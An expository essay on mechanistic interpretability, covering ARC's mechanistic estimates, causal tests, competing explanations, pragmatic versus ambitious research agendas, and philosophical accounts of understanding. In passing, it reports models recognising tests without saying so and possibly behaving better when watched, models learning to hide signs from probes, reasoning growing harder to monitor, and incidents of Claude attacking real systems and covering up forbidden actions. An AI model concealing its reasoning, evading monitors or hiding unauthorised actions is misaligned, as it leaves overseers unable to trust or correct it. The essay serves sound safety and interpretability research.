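ARC calls such an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that the network behaves on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, a rough analysis suggests its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs somebody tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the analysis connects the tested inputs with the others. If the network does always output 1, there should be a reason in the weights, and a better explanation would include it. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, admits that ARC has no precise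 definition of "mechanistic".

There is also a loophole like the one lookup tables created for the construction criterion. The explanation could contain the right answer, and the estimating program could copy it. ARC closes this loophole by requiring good estimates for questions picked at random from a family so large that the explanation is too short to list all the answers.

ARC cares about this standard because sampling is impractical for very rare events. For example, an AI system might cause a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If someone can tell from the system's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of catastrophe. Measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10<sup>18</sup>.

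An explanation could pass ARC's test without anyone understanding it. Neyman expects that explanations of real networks could be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves, and that an algorithm would read them instead. A model could therefore pass the test completely without anyone being closer to knowing how to write that model.

### Three very small networks

In January 2026, ARC published a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand language models fully. ARC's *AlgZoo*, by Jacob Hilton, describes three of them, all recurrent networks that read a list of numbers in order and then output the position of the second-largest.

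| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of a hand-built network | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Less efficient than sampling |

With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. The hand-built network for this case has two neurons, which start at 0. At each step, it updates them with

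$$h \leftarrow \text{ReLU}\left(\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} h + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} x\right)$$

When the input is 3 and then 5, the neurons' values are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. A final matrix turns (2, 0) into scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. In general, the first position's score is the second number minus the first, and the second position's score is the negative of that.

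The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off. For some pairs of numbers, it multiplies the two by factors that differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so it makes a mistake only when the numbers are almost equal. From the difference between the factors, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as closely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

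ARC has a second, harder standard for deciding whether an explanation is complete, called surprise accounting. It measures in bits how much coincidence the explanation depends on. A check that had an even chance of failing adds 1 bit. For the network with 10 parameters, 14 checks on the signs and sizes of weights add 14 bits, four comparisons add 4, and two near-equalities, each to within 1 part in 2,048, add 11 each, for a total of 40 bits. Hilton thinks it is plausible that training had to do about 40 bits of selection to find these weights, which would leave nothing to explain.

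This analysis went through every case separately, which soon becomes impossible in deeper networks because the number of cases grows exponentially. For the network with 432 parameters, ARC had to look for features instead. Two of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far. One stores the largest number before the latest, and the other stores how far the latest number exceeds it. After the numbers 3 and 5, they hold 3 and 2. If the next number is 4, the first becomes 5 and the second becomes 0. Three more neurons each store how far the latest number falls short of a maximum. For one, the maximum covers all the numbers so far, and for the other two it leaves out one recent number.

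ARC used this idea to write a network by hand that gets 99% of lists right, though it needed 22 neurons. ARC's account of the first five neurons in the trained network has small errors, and ARC could not say how they add up. It also has not explained how most of the other 11 neurons are connected to one another. Running the trained network on 10,000 random lists takes almost no time and measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to match this by analysing the weights.

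ARC can build a network that does the task better than the trained one, but it still can't explain why the trained one is right 95.3% of the time. ARC therefore meets the weak version of the construction criterion but not its own standard, even though the trained network has less than a millionth as many parameters as GPT-3.

### Untrained networks and rare outputs

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

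The method can be worked out by hand for one neuron. Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and sets negative numbers to zero. The sum has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or 1.99. This calculation requires no sampling, while estimating the average with a typical error of 1% would take about 21,000 random inputs. In later layers the neurons are not independent, because they share inputs, so the algorithm also tracks the correlations between pairs of neurons and, if time allows, larger groups.

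ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the algorithm was sometimes as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much computation as *N* samples take, it could sometimes estimate the probabilities of rare events to within 30%, even when they were a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* and sampling would most likely have found no examples. The program is often slower than sampling because ARC has not tried to make it run efficiently on real hardware.

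The method works because random weights contain no hidden patterns, so a bell curve with a few corrections describes each layer well. Training creates the kinds of patterns the method leaves out. ARC hopes to record these patterns as training adds them, but has not yet shown how. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

Methods that use a model's internals have been less successful on trained transformers. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways of estimating how likely a small transformer is to output a particular rare token. A method that searched for inputs likely to produce the token did better than one that modelled the transformer's activations, though both beat ordinary sampling.

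Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives an example with a full-size model in *Returning to ARC*. Someone can generate simple maths problems at random, give them to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that figure by analysing how GPT-5.6 works. Christiano points out that in mathematics and physics people have almost always explained surprising results eventually, and he thinks it very likely that neural networks have explanations too. He puts the chance that finding one would take only about as much effort as training the network below one half. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

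### Swapping activations

Causal tests check whether the steps in an explanation really happen inside the network, rather than requiring an accuracy figure. The strong version of the construction criterion also requires the steps to happen there.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues gave the idea an exact form in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. The researcher has found activations that seem to hold the sum of the first two. To test this, they run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and save those activations, then run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and paste the saved activations in. If the explanation is right, the network should now calculate 9 + 3 and answer 12. If the activations hold only the first number, the network should calculate 4 + 2 + 3 and answer 9. The explanation's score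 is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer. If every swap works, the explanation is a causal abstraction of the network.

Causal scrubbing, which the non-profit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, swaps many activations at once. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter. According to OpenAI's explanation of how a sparse model closes a string in Python, for example, only the type of the opening quotation mark matters. If that's right, swapping the activations at that mark for those from any other string that opens with the same type shouldn't raise the loss. The test makes all the swaps the explanation allows and measures how much the loss rises. If the original model has a loss of 0.15, the scrubbed model has a loss of 0.20 and guessing gives 0.69, the explanation accounts for 91% of the model's improvement over guessing.

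OpenAI tested its circuits using average activations, which is a weaker test than full causal scrubbing. An explanation can also pass a scrubbing test if its mistakes cancel out.

Someone can pass a causal test without being able to build the mechanism they tested. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's representation of Texas with one of California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model uses a representation of the state, but nobody could write the layers that produce it. Conversely, someone can write a working network that adds with the Clock algorithm, but that network would not explain one that adds with the Pizza algorithm.

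### When several explanations pass

Networks that perform equally well on a task can work in very different ways. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, found this in thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. These differences are compatible with causal tests, since each network could still have its own correct explanation. But in 2025, two groups found that a single network can have many explanations that all pass such tests.

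Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps:

- A or B is 1, but not both.
- A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

Researchers found 85 different circuits in one small network trained on this task, each of which gave perfect answers without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit could be read as a combination of logical steps in more than 500 ways. When they instead looked for activations that matched a candidate algorithm, several different algorithms passed, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the network.

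To test whether a network follows a program, a researcher has to say which activations correspond to each of the program's variables. Most researchers allow only simple correspondences, such as directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, a language model with random weights got a perfect score on this kind of test for the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", although the model could not do the task.

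This is possible because a random network still carries information about its input, as Heap and colleagues found with SAEs. A powerful enough function can recover the input from the activations, compute the value the program's variable should have, and map the result back to activations. The function then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Restricting researchers to directions prevents this, but it assumes that networks represent things as directions, and some may not.

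Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not be necessary if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. A builder could use any of the explanations of XOR to write a working circuit. But if two explanations agree on every test so far and disagree about a new situation, someone who wants to know what the model will do there can't use those tests to choose between them.

### Testing the methods on a known answer

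Another approach is to test methods of explanation on a system people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviour.

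In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and disabling 1,560 others stopped all three games from running. The other 385 affected only one or two of the games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed performs a basic operation that the other two games happened not to use, so it would be misleading to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them has the function of controlling brightness.

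The methods found real patterns in the data but did not produce an engineer's description of the chip, in which transistors form logic gates, and the gates form parts such as registers and an adder. Engineers had built the chip from such a description, so people understood it by the construction criterion even though the methods failed. Researchers who study language models can also record every activation and remove any part, so experiments that remove neurons or attention heads and name them after the task that suffers could fail in the same way.

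Compiled transformers allow a similar test of interpretability methods, since whoever wrote the program knows the right answer. The right answer is harder to be sure of with trained networks. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published two trained networks as puzzles, and asked people to find the secret rule he had used to label each network's training data and the mechanism the network had learned. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* reports on the second puzzle, a transformer. The solvers worked out how it assigned labels but did not find Casper's rule, and argued that nobody could find it from the network because the network had not learned it. If they were right, a researcher who reported Casper's rule as the network's mechanism would have been wrong, even though that was the expected answer.

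Developers can also deliberately give a model a bad habit and see whether investigators find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method for translating activations into text on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents that used the translations were better at finding what was wrong than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. But the test had a known answer, and passing it didn't require the ability to build the model, which neither the agents nor anyone else had.

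### What can people do with an explanation?

Many researchers now ask whether an explanation helps people detect, fix or control something. For example, during the safety checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, translated activations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples from model design. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer, and a finding about the internals of vision transformers led to improved versions of them.

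Usefulness is the test least related to construction. Someone who knows Gromov's formulas can build a network that adds, but can't use them to tell whether a chat assistant is lying. A linear probe might help with that, even if the person who trained it knows nothing about how the assistant produces an answer.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has made usefulness its main standard. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models over the previous year. It now looks for problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and that interpretability researchers are well placed to solve. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and can be tested on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model,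 reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail. They still allow curiosity-driven research, but recommend limiting the time spent on it and checking the results on a proxy task.

The disappointing results with SAEs were one reason for the change. Another was that current models have begun to show behaviour that safety researchers used to discuss only as a future possibility, and which they can now investigate. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised Anthropic's tests of its behaviour as tests. Anthropic's researchers could reduce this awareness by adding or subtracting directions in the model's activations, and then see how it behaved, without needing a full account of how the model works. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes "a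 really simple, really boring technique" that actually works.

One reader of Nanda's post objected that people can rarely predict what the most important discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before they had worked out the theories. A team that only pursues projects with a clear use within ten years might never start on such work.

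Leo Gao, who led the work on SAEs for GPT-4 at OpenAI, defended trying to understand networks completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A programmer who can see the program's whole state often discovers that several assumptions were wrong. A complete view would matter most for a model that hides its intentions, since its outputs would look the same as those of a model that hides nothing.

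Gao's second reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. He compares working without this understanding to changing a program's settings at random until a fault goes away.

Gao also disagrees that the ambitious approach lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace activations with predictions from written descriptions, as Paulo and Belrose did, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use easier versions and gradually make them harder. Gao points to a circuit found in 2022, which involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty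 with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He thinks better measures could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, but admits that full understanding might be impossible.

A sceptical reply to Gao argued that complete understanding is out of reach, because models pick up much of the detail of the world and nobody can hold all that detail in their head. Even to answer one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. Rough arguments might be enough for practical purposes, but they can mislead, because other components can take over when researchers switch one off, and some attention heads work against the answer that others promote. The critic also asked why the project should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if rough arguments are all that anyone can hope for. The critic still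 supported continuing most of the research that Gao described, because it might produce new tools and apply to future systems.

Another respondent supported Gao by arguing that if developers train a model until a probe no longer detects anything bad, the model may learn to hide the signs instead of behaving better. Hiding them might be harder if developers could explain the whole mechanism, and the explanation might also show them what to correct. The respondent thought ambitious work could produce useful results given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time there is and how likely researchers are to reach a complete explanation in that time.

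A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also turned to nearer-term goals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking the networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and descriptions of models at other levels of detail.

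One of Lindsey's reasons is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. The team also has to investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of its situation led to the decision.

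The results so far also influenced the change. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

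## What kinds of explanation give understanding?

A well-tested explanation of a model can still fail to answer the question somebody asked. Suppose a story begins "Anna Kowalczyk opened the door", and when "Anna" appears again later, a transformer gives "Kowalczyk" a high probability of coming next. Someone who asks why might want to know what makes this a good prediction, what steps lead to it, which parts of the model carry out those steps, how training produced those parts, or why many different transformers do the same thing.

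### The task, the algorithm and the parts

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any system that processes information at three levels. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend his scheme to interpretability researchers and illustrate it with a cash register:

- At the computational level, the register adds.
- At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal numbers, add the units first and carry to the tens.
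- At the implementation level, gears or silicon chips carry out these steps.

A computational explanation of the name completion mostly describes stories. Nobody can guess a character's surname in advance, but once a story has given it, it is likely to come up again. Suppose that in stories of this kind the surname follows 30% of later mentions of the first name. If nothing else in the sentence helps, the best probability a model can give the surname is 0.3, however the model works inside. This explains why any good predictor would favour "Kowalczyk", but not how a transformer does it. Marr thought people should start at this level, just as someone studying how birds fly should start with aerodynamics rather than feathers. He et al. think interpretability researchers have mostly neglected it.

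An algorithmic explanation gives the steps a model follows. An induction head finds the position whose record of the previous token is "Anna" and copies the token there. Another program could find the earlier "Anna", add one to its position number, and copy the token at the resulting position. The two programs always give the same answers, so nobody could tell which one a model uses without looking inside it. A program that used only the most recent "Anna" would be easier to rule out. If "Anna" had been followed twice by "Kowalczyk" and then once by "said", this program would predict "said", while an induction head would still favour "Kowalczyk" by two to one.

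*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers make too little use of behavioural evidence. Many of them contrast studying a model's behaviour with studying its mechanisms, but the model's responses to unusual prompts and its patterns of failure can show which mechanisms are worth looking for.

An implementation-level explanation identifies the two attention heads that perform the computation in a particular model, so that a researcher can switch them off. But researchers use "implementation" in different ways. He et al. would count "these neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural" as a claim about implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the word for the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs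 them, and say we know essentially everything about that level. They place the search for circuits at the algorithmic level. Depending on the definition, researchers can correctly describe a language model's implementation as fully known or as the main open problem.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic?

The philosopher Carl Craver and others describe a mechanism as parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the thing to be explained. According to *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Thompson, 2021), the textbook example in neuroscience is the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, which results from channels in the cell's membrane opening and closing. In the name example, the parts are two attention heads, and their activities are attending to positions and adding to the residual stream. The organisation matters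 as much as the parts, because the same two heads would not complete the name if their layers were swapped.

On this view, the variables in a model of a mechanism have to correspond to real parts, and the relations between the variables to what those parts do. Giving the right outputs isn't enough. Philosophers distinguish a "how-possibly" model, which describes a way the behaviour could arise, from a "how-actually" model, which describes how it does arise. A hand-written induction head is a how-possibly model of a trained transformer. Researchers can turn it into a how-actually model by finding such heads in the trained transformer and checking that changing them has the expected effects. Anyone who meets only the weak version of the construction criterion has a how-possibly model.

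Some philosophers think we can explain an ability without mentioning physical parts. Thompson describes Robert Cummins's view that we explain a complicated ability by breaking it down into simpler ones, as an assembly line divides production into tasks that unskilled workers can do. An example is "Remember what came after each word, find the earlier 'Anna', repeat what came next", which could apply equally to a transformer, a recurrent network or a human reader. Craver and his allies reply that such an explanation is only a sketch of a mechanism until somebody finds the parts.

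Each step in an explanation can itself be explained. "The head attends to 'Kowalczyk'" is one step in explaining the prediction, and that step can be explained in terms of queries and keys. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating only one of these levels as real. They conclude that researchers shouldn't assume a network has one true set of parts. It may not be a problem, then, if sparse autoencoders of different sizes produce different lists of features. A short list might be better for steering a model and a long one for detecting deception.

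Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network that generalises to new inputs contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation", and they argue that there is only one. For them, an account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. By this standard, a program that adds one to a position number would be a wrong account of an induction head, although it gives the right answers. It is useful to distinguish matching a model's intermediate steps from matching only its outputs, but this doesn't require the correct account to be unique. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one tiny XOR network that each gave perfect answers, and anyone who believes in a single ur-explanation has to say which of them, if any, belongs to it.

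The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a person depends on what she already knows and wants to do. They quote a maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". They also admit that an explanation of a model may not explain the system around it. If a chat assistant looked up Anna's surname with a search tool, an account of its attention heads would not fully explain its answer.

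### Explaining the training instead

Thompson distinguishes explaining something by its parts from explaining it by its history, using an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. An explanation of the destruction of Hiroshima has to describe both how a nuclear chain reaction works and how an aeroplane carried the bomb there.

A historical explanation of the name completion describes how training produced it. Suppose that a model without induction heads gives "Kowalczyk" a probability of 0.0001 after "Anna", and that induction heads would raise this to 0.3, which is how often the surname actually follows. When it does follow, the loss falls from 9.2 to 1.2. In the other 70% of cases, the loss rises by about 0.36, because the model has taken probability away from the other words. On average, the loss at such mentions falls by about 2.2, so gradient descent favours weights that copy names.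 If no name or phrase in the training text ever occurred twice, copying would not lower the loss, and we would not expect training to produce the heads. This kind of explanation therefore helps to predict what training on other texts would have produced, but it doesn't show which heads complete the name in a particular model.

Lillicrap and Kording concluded that, at least for now, we should explain how networks learn rather than how they work once trained. People who understand the short code that defines and trains a network can adapt it to new problems, whereas the trained weights are of little use beyond the task they already do. Lillicrap and Kording also had evidence that trained networks have no short description. Researchers could not easily compress networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test, below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody could understand the compressed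 versions either.

They considered the objection that a short description might work for brains, just as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every atom. They replied that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and are soon unaffected by their past, while every brain cell may be different and may carry effects of the animal's whole life. A short description might still predict some things, but it could not perform a task that depends on a vast number of facts about the world.

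In the short manuscript *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) argue that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. If a programmer makes a mistake in ordinary code, people can always work out what it will affect and why. If someone makes a mistake in the design of a deep network, people often can't do this and have to find a remedy by trial and error. Ierusalem and Senin also doubt that we understand code because it is short. If a network had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, we would still understand the code better.

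They propose that an adequate description must cover the system at every level of abstraction, leave no surprises between one level and the next, and remain consistent with new facts. They would accept that people understood neural networks if someone who was told that the best model for a task has 100 layers could correct the number to 101.

Requiring a description at every possible level of abstraction is too high a standard, because nobody has one for anything. But the training code does leave a large gap. Zhong and colleagues trained many small transformers to add, and some learned the Clock algorithm while others learned the Pizza. Someone who had read all the code, including the settings that differed between runs, would not have known this in advance. Lillicrap and Kording can reply that they never claimed to understand the trained weights, but someone who knows only the training code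 still has to run it to find out what the model learns.

### Laws of learning

A general theory of learning could narrow this gap by connecting the recipe to its results. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a law as a statement that holds in all cases and not by accident. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, but "all members of this school board are bald" is not, even if it happens to be true.

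Thompson describes a kind of explanation that deliberately leaves out most of a system's parts. Physically very different nerve cells can fire in the same pattern in response to an input current. Researchers explained this by showing that one simple set of equations describes all the cells in such a group, so their other differences don't matter to the pattern. A similar explanation of name completion would show which properties of a transformer, such as its width or its random starting weights, don't affect whether it learns to copy.

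Some of the results on calculating weights are a start. Im and colleagues' formula for the output matrix early in training applies to any text. It compares how often one token follows another with how often it would if every token were equally likely. If "Kowalczyk" never follows "Anna" in the training text, training first changes this matrix to make the surname slightly less likely after "Anna". The formula is right about this stage, but the model only later becomes able to copy a new name. Jeong and colleagues' calculation that certain networks would get exactly 149 test questions right is as precise as a law needs to be, but it covers only tasks with the structure of a mathematical group.

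Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect more laws to come from several research programmes. One is developmental interpretability, which studies how a network changes during training, often using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. They think interpretability has so far resembled naming every beetle in a forest without learning how beetles evolved or live together. A list of millions of features would have the same limitation, and a theory of training would help explain why those features are there.

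### Choosing between explanations

The same paper proposes a way to decide which of two explanations is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and define most of them mathematically. These virtues include accuracy, simplicity, and making predictions that could turn out wrong, as well as two that are less familiar.

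One is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation *E* connects several observations *x<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\text{co-explanation} = \log_2 \frac{P(x_1, x_2, \ldots \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose that a model completes repeated names and also repeated serial numbers. One researcher thinks that one mechanism produces both behaviours, and that training had a one-half chance of creating it. The probability of seeing both behaviours is then 1/2, against 1/4 if they were independent, so the co-explanation is 1 bit. Another researcher thinks there are two separate mechanisms, each with a one-half chance. The probability of seeing both behaviours is then 1/4, so the co-explanation is 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite induction heads as a good case because models reuse them for many tasks. They criticise most work on circuits for explaining one behaviour at a time.

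The other is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve this score:

$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}$$

Someone could protect the induction account from an awkward result by adding "except for names that begin with Q". If this exception takes 20 bits to state, it is worth adding only when it shortens the encoding of the observations by at least 20 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that explanations from sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary. Some features can change value with little effect on what the model does next, and researchers often add features without a clear reason. Scoring an autoencoder by the length of its full description, instead of the number of active features, reduces unwanted feature splitting.

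They compare four methods and judge compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about a network's accuracy, to be the most promising. But they rate even compact proofs as only middling in their use of general laws, and they rate the other three (clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuits) as poor.

Some people doubt that simplicity is a sign of truth. Thompson quotes a comparison of a fixed preference for simple theories to a broken thermometer that always reads zero. If the true explanation of a language model is very complicated, a preference for simple accounts would lead researchers away from it.

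### What a person has to be able to do

An explanation can also be true without anyone understanding it. Thompson gives the example of a true explanation sent by aliens that no human could follow. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be about as unreadable. People often feel they understand something when they don't. In Craver's words, "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Several philosophers have therefore tried to say what a person who understands something can do.

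In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that squeezing it will raise the pressure. A person who works out a transformer's next token by hand only does exact calculations, so she fails this test. But someone who knows about induction heads can see that the model will still complete the name if we replace "Anna" with "Olga" throughout the story.

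Understanding a whole language model in this way would require knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict roughly how it will respond to new kinds of text. Guessing that it will say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France wouldn't count, because the guess doesn't rely on knowledge of those mechanisms. OpenAI's researchers met this standard for one small circuit when they recognized that its method of averaging over brackets would fail on long lists.

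de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. GPT-2's weights could therefore become easier to understand without changing, if researchers develop better concepts and skills.

Alison Hills (2016) describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, including following an explanation, constructing one and adapting it. Suppose a guest list with one name per line includes "Kowalczyk, Anna", and "Anna" appears again later. A student who has only memorised the account of induction heads might say that the model will complete the surname again, but one who understands it will see that the head copies whatever came after "Anna", which here is a line break. Hills's account applies to one fact at a time, so a person could understand why a model completes names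 without knowing why it refuses a request. Understanding the model in general would require these abilities for a great many of its behaviours.

In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways. His account covers understanding of any kind, including of people and works of art. By this standard, a file of GPT-2's weights gives nobody any understanding, because people can't do anything useful with 124 million numbers in their heads. A mental picture of two attention heads is much more useful, because someone can imagine removing one and work out what would happen.

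Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), adds that the representation should be small compared with what a person can get out of it. He tells of a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one line, he would have been lost, whereas a logician remembers a few principles and reconstructs the rest. To measure this, Wilkenfeld borrows a rule from statistics that adds the length of a general hypothesis to the length of whatever it leaves unexplained:

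$$\text{total length} = L(\text{hypothesis}) + L(\text{data given the hypothesis})$$

Suppose somebody tests a model on 1,000 invented names and it completes 980 of them correctly. Listing each success or failure takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "it copies what followed the earlier mention" takes 100 bits to state, and a list of the 20 exceptions takes about 140, the total is 240 bits.

For Wilkenfeld, a short, compressed form gives understanding only if people can use it to reconstruct the details. Scientists may rely on computers, as long as they know what sort of result to expect and how to use it. Someone who only knew which button to press to get predictions would understand very little. The same applies to researchers who can predict what a language model will do only by running it or querying another model. On this account, to understand a language model well, a person would need a few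 principles from which she could work out most of what people want to know about it. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such principles exist for trained networks.

These accounts leave open how accurate the principles have to be. *Understanding and The Facts* (Elgin, 2007) argues that understanding doesn't have to consist of truths, since scientists use idealised models that are strictly false. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* adds that many real regularities show up only under such idealisations. The statement that an induction head copies the token after the earlier "Anna" is also an idealisation, because the head in the hand-built example gave the match 99.8% of its attention, not all of it. Elgin would still count a person who relied on this statement as understanding the head, provided that the person's whole account stayed connected to the facts by what Elgin's 2017 book *True Enough*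 calls a "tether".

Other philosophers, including Kareem Khalifa, reply that the false parts of a theory contribute nothing to understanding. Wilkenfeld finds their arguments at least moderately convincing and keeps accuracy as a requirement, though he says his account could do without it. For a language model, it matters a lot which simplifications are harmless. Someone who wants to know why the model usually completes names can ignore the missing 0.2%. But if a signal passed through 100 such steps and lost 0.2% at each, only about 82% of it would be left.

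## Is being able to build the model necessary or sufficient for understanding it?

Someone who knows that an induction head copies whatever followed the earlier "Anna" can write down the weights of one. For a single attention head, understanding and being able to build go together, but it is less clear that they must for a whole language model. Under the construction criterion, nobody could deeply understand a model without being able to build it, which makes the ability necessary but not necessarily sufficient. Bushnaq also treated a language model written in Python as proof that its author had understood the algorithms, which would make the ability sufficient too.

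### What building can reveal

The case for the criterion goes like this:

1. Anyone who deeply understands how a model works knows every step that makes a real difference to what it does.
2. Anyone who knows these steps could write them down as a program.
3. A program with all these steps would perform about as well as the model.
4. So anyone who deeply understands the model could build an equivalent one without blind optimisation.

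If the program performs badly, its author must have missed a step or got one wrong. An explanation in words can hide such gaps. For example, a reader may not notice that "the head attends to the earlier name" leaves out what happens when there are two earlier names, but a programmer has to decide.

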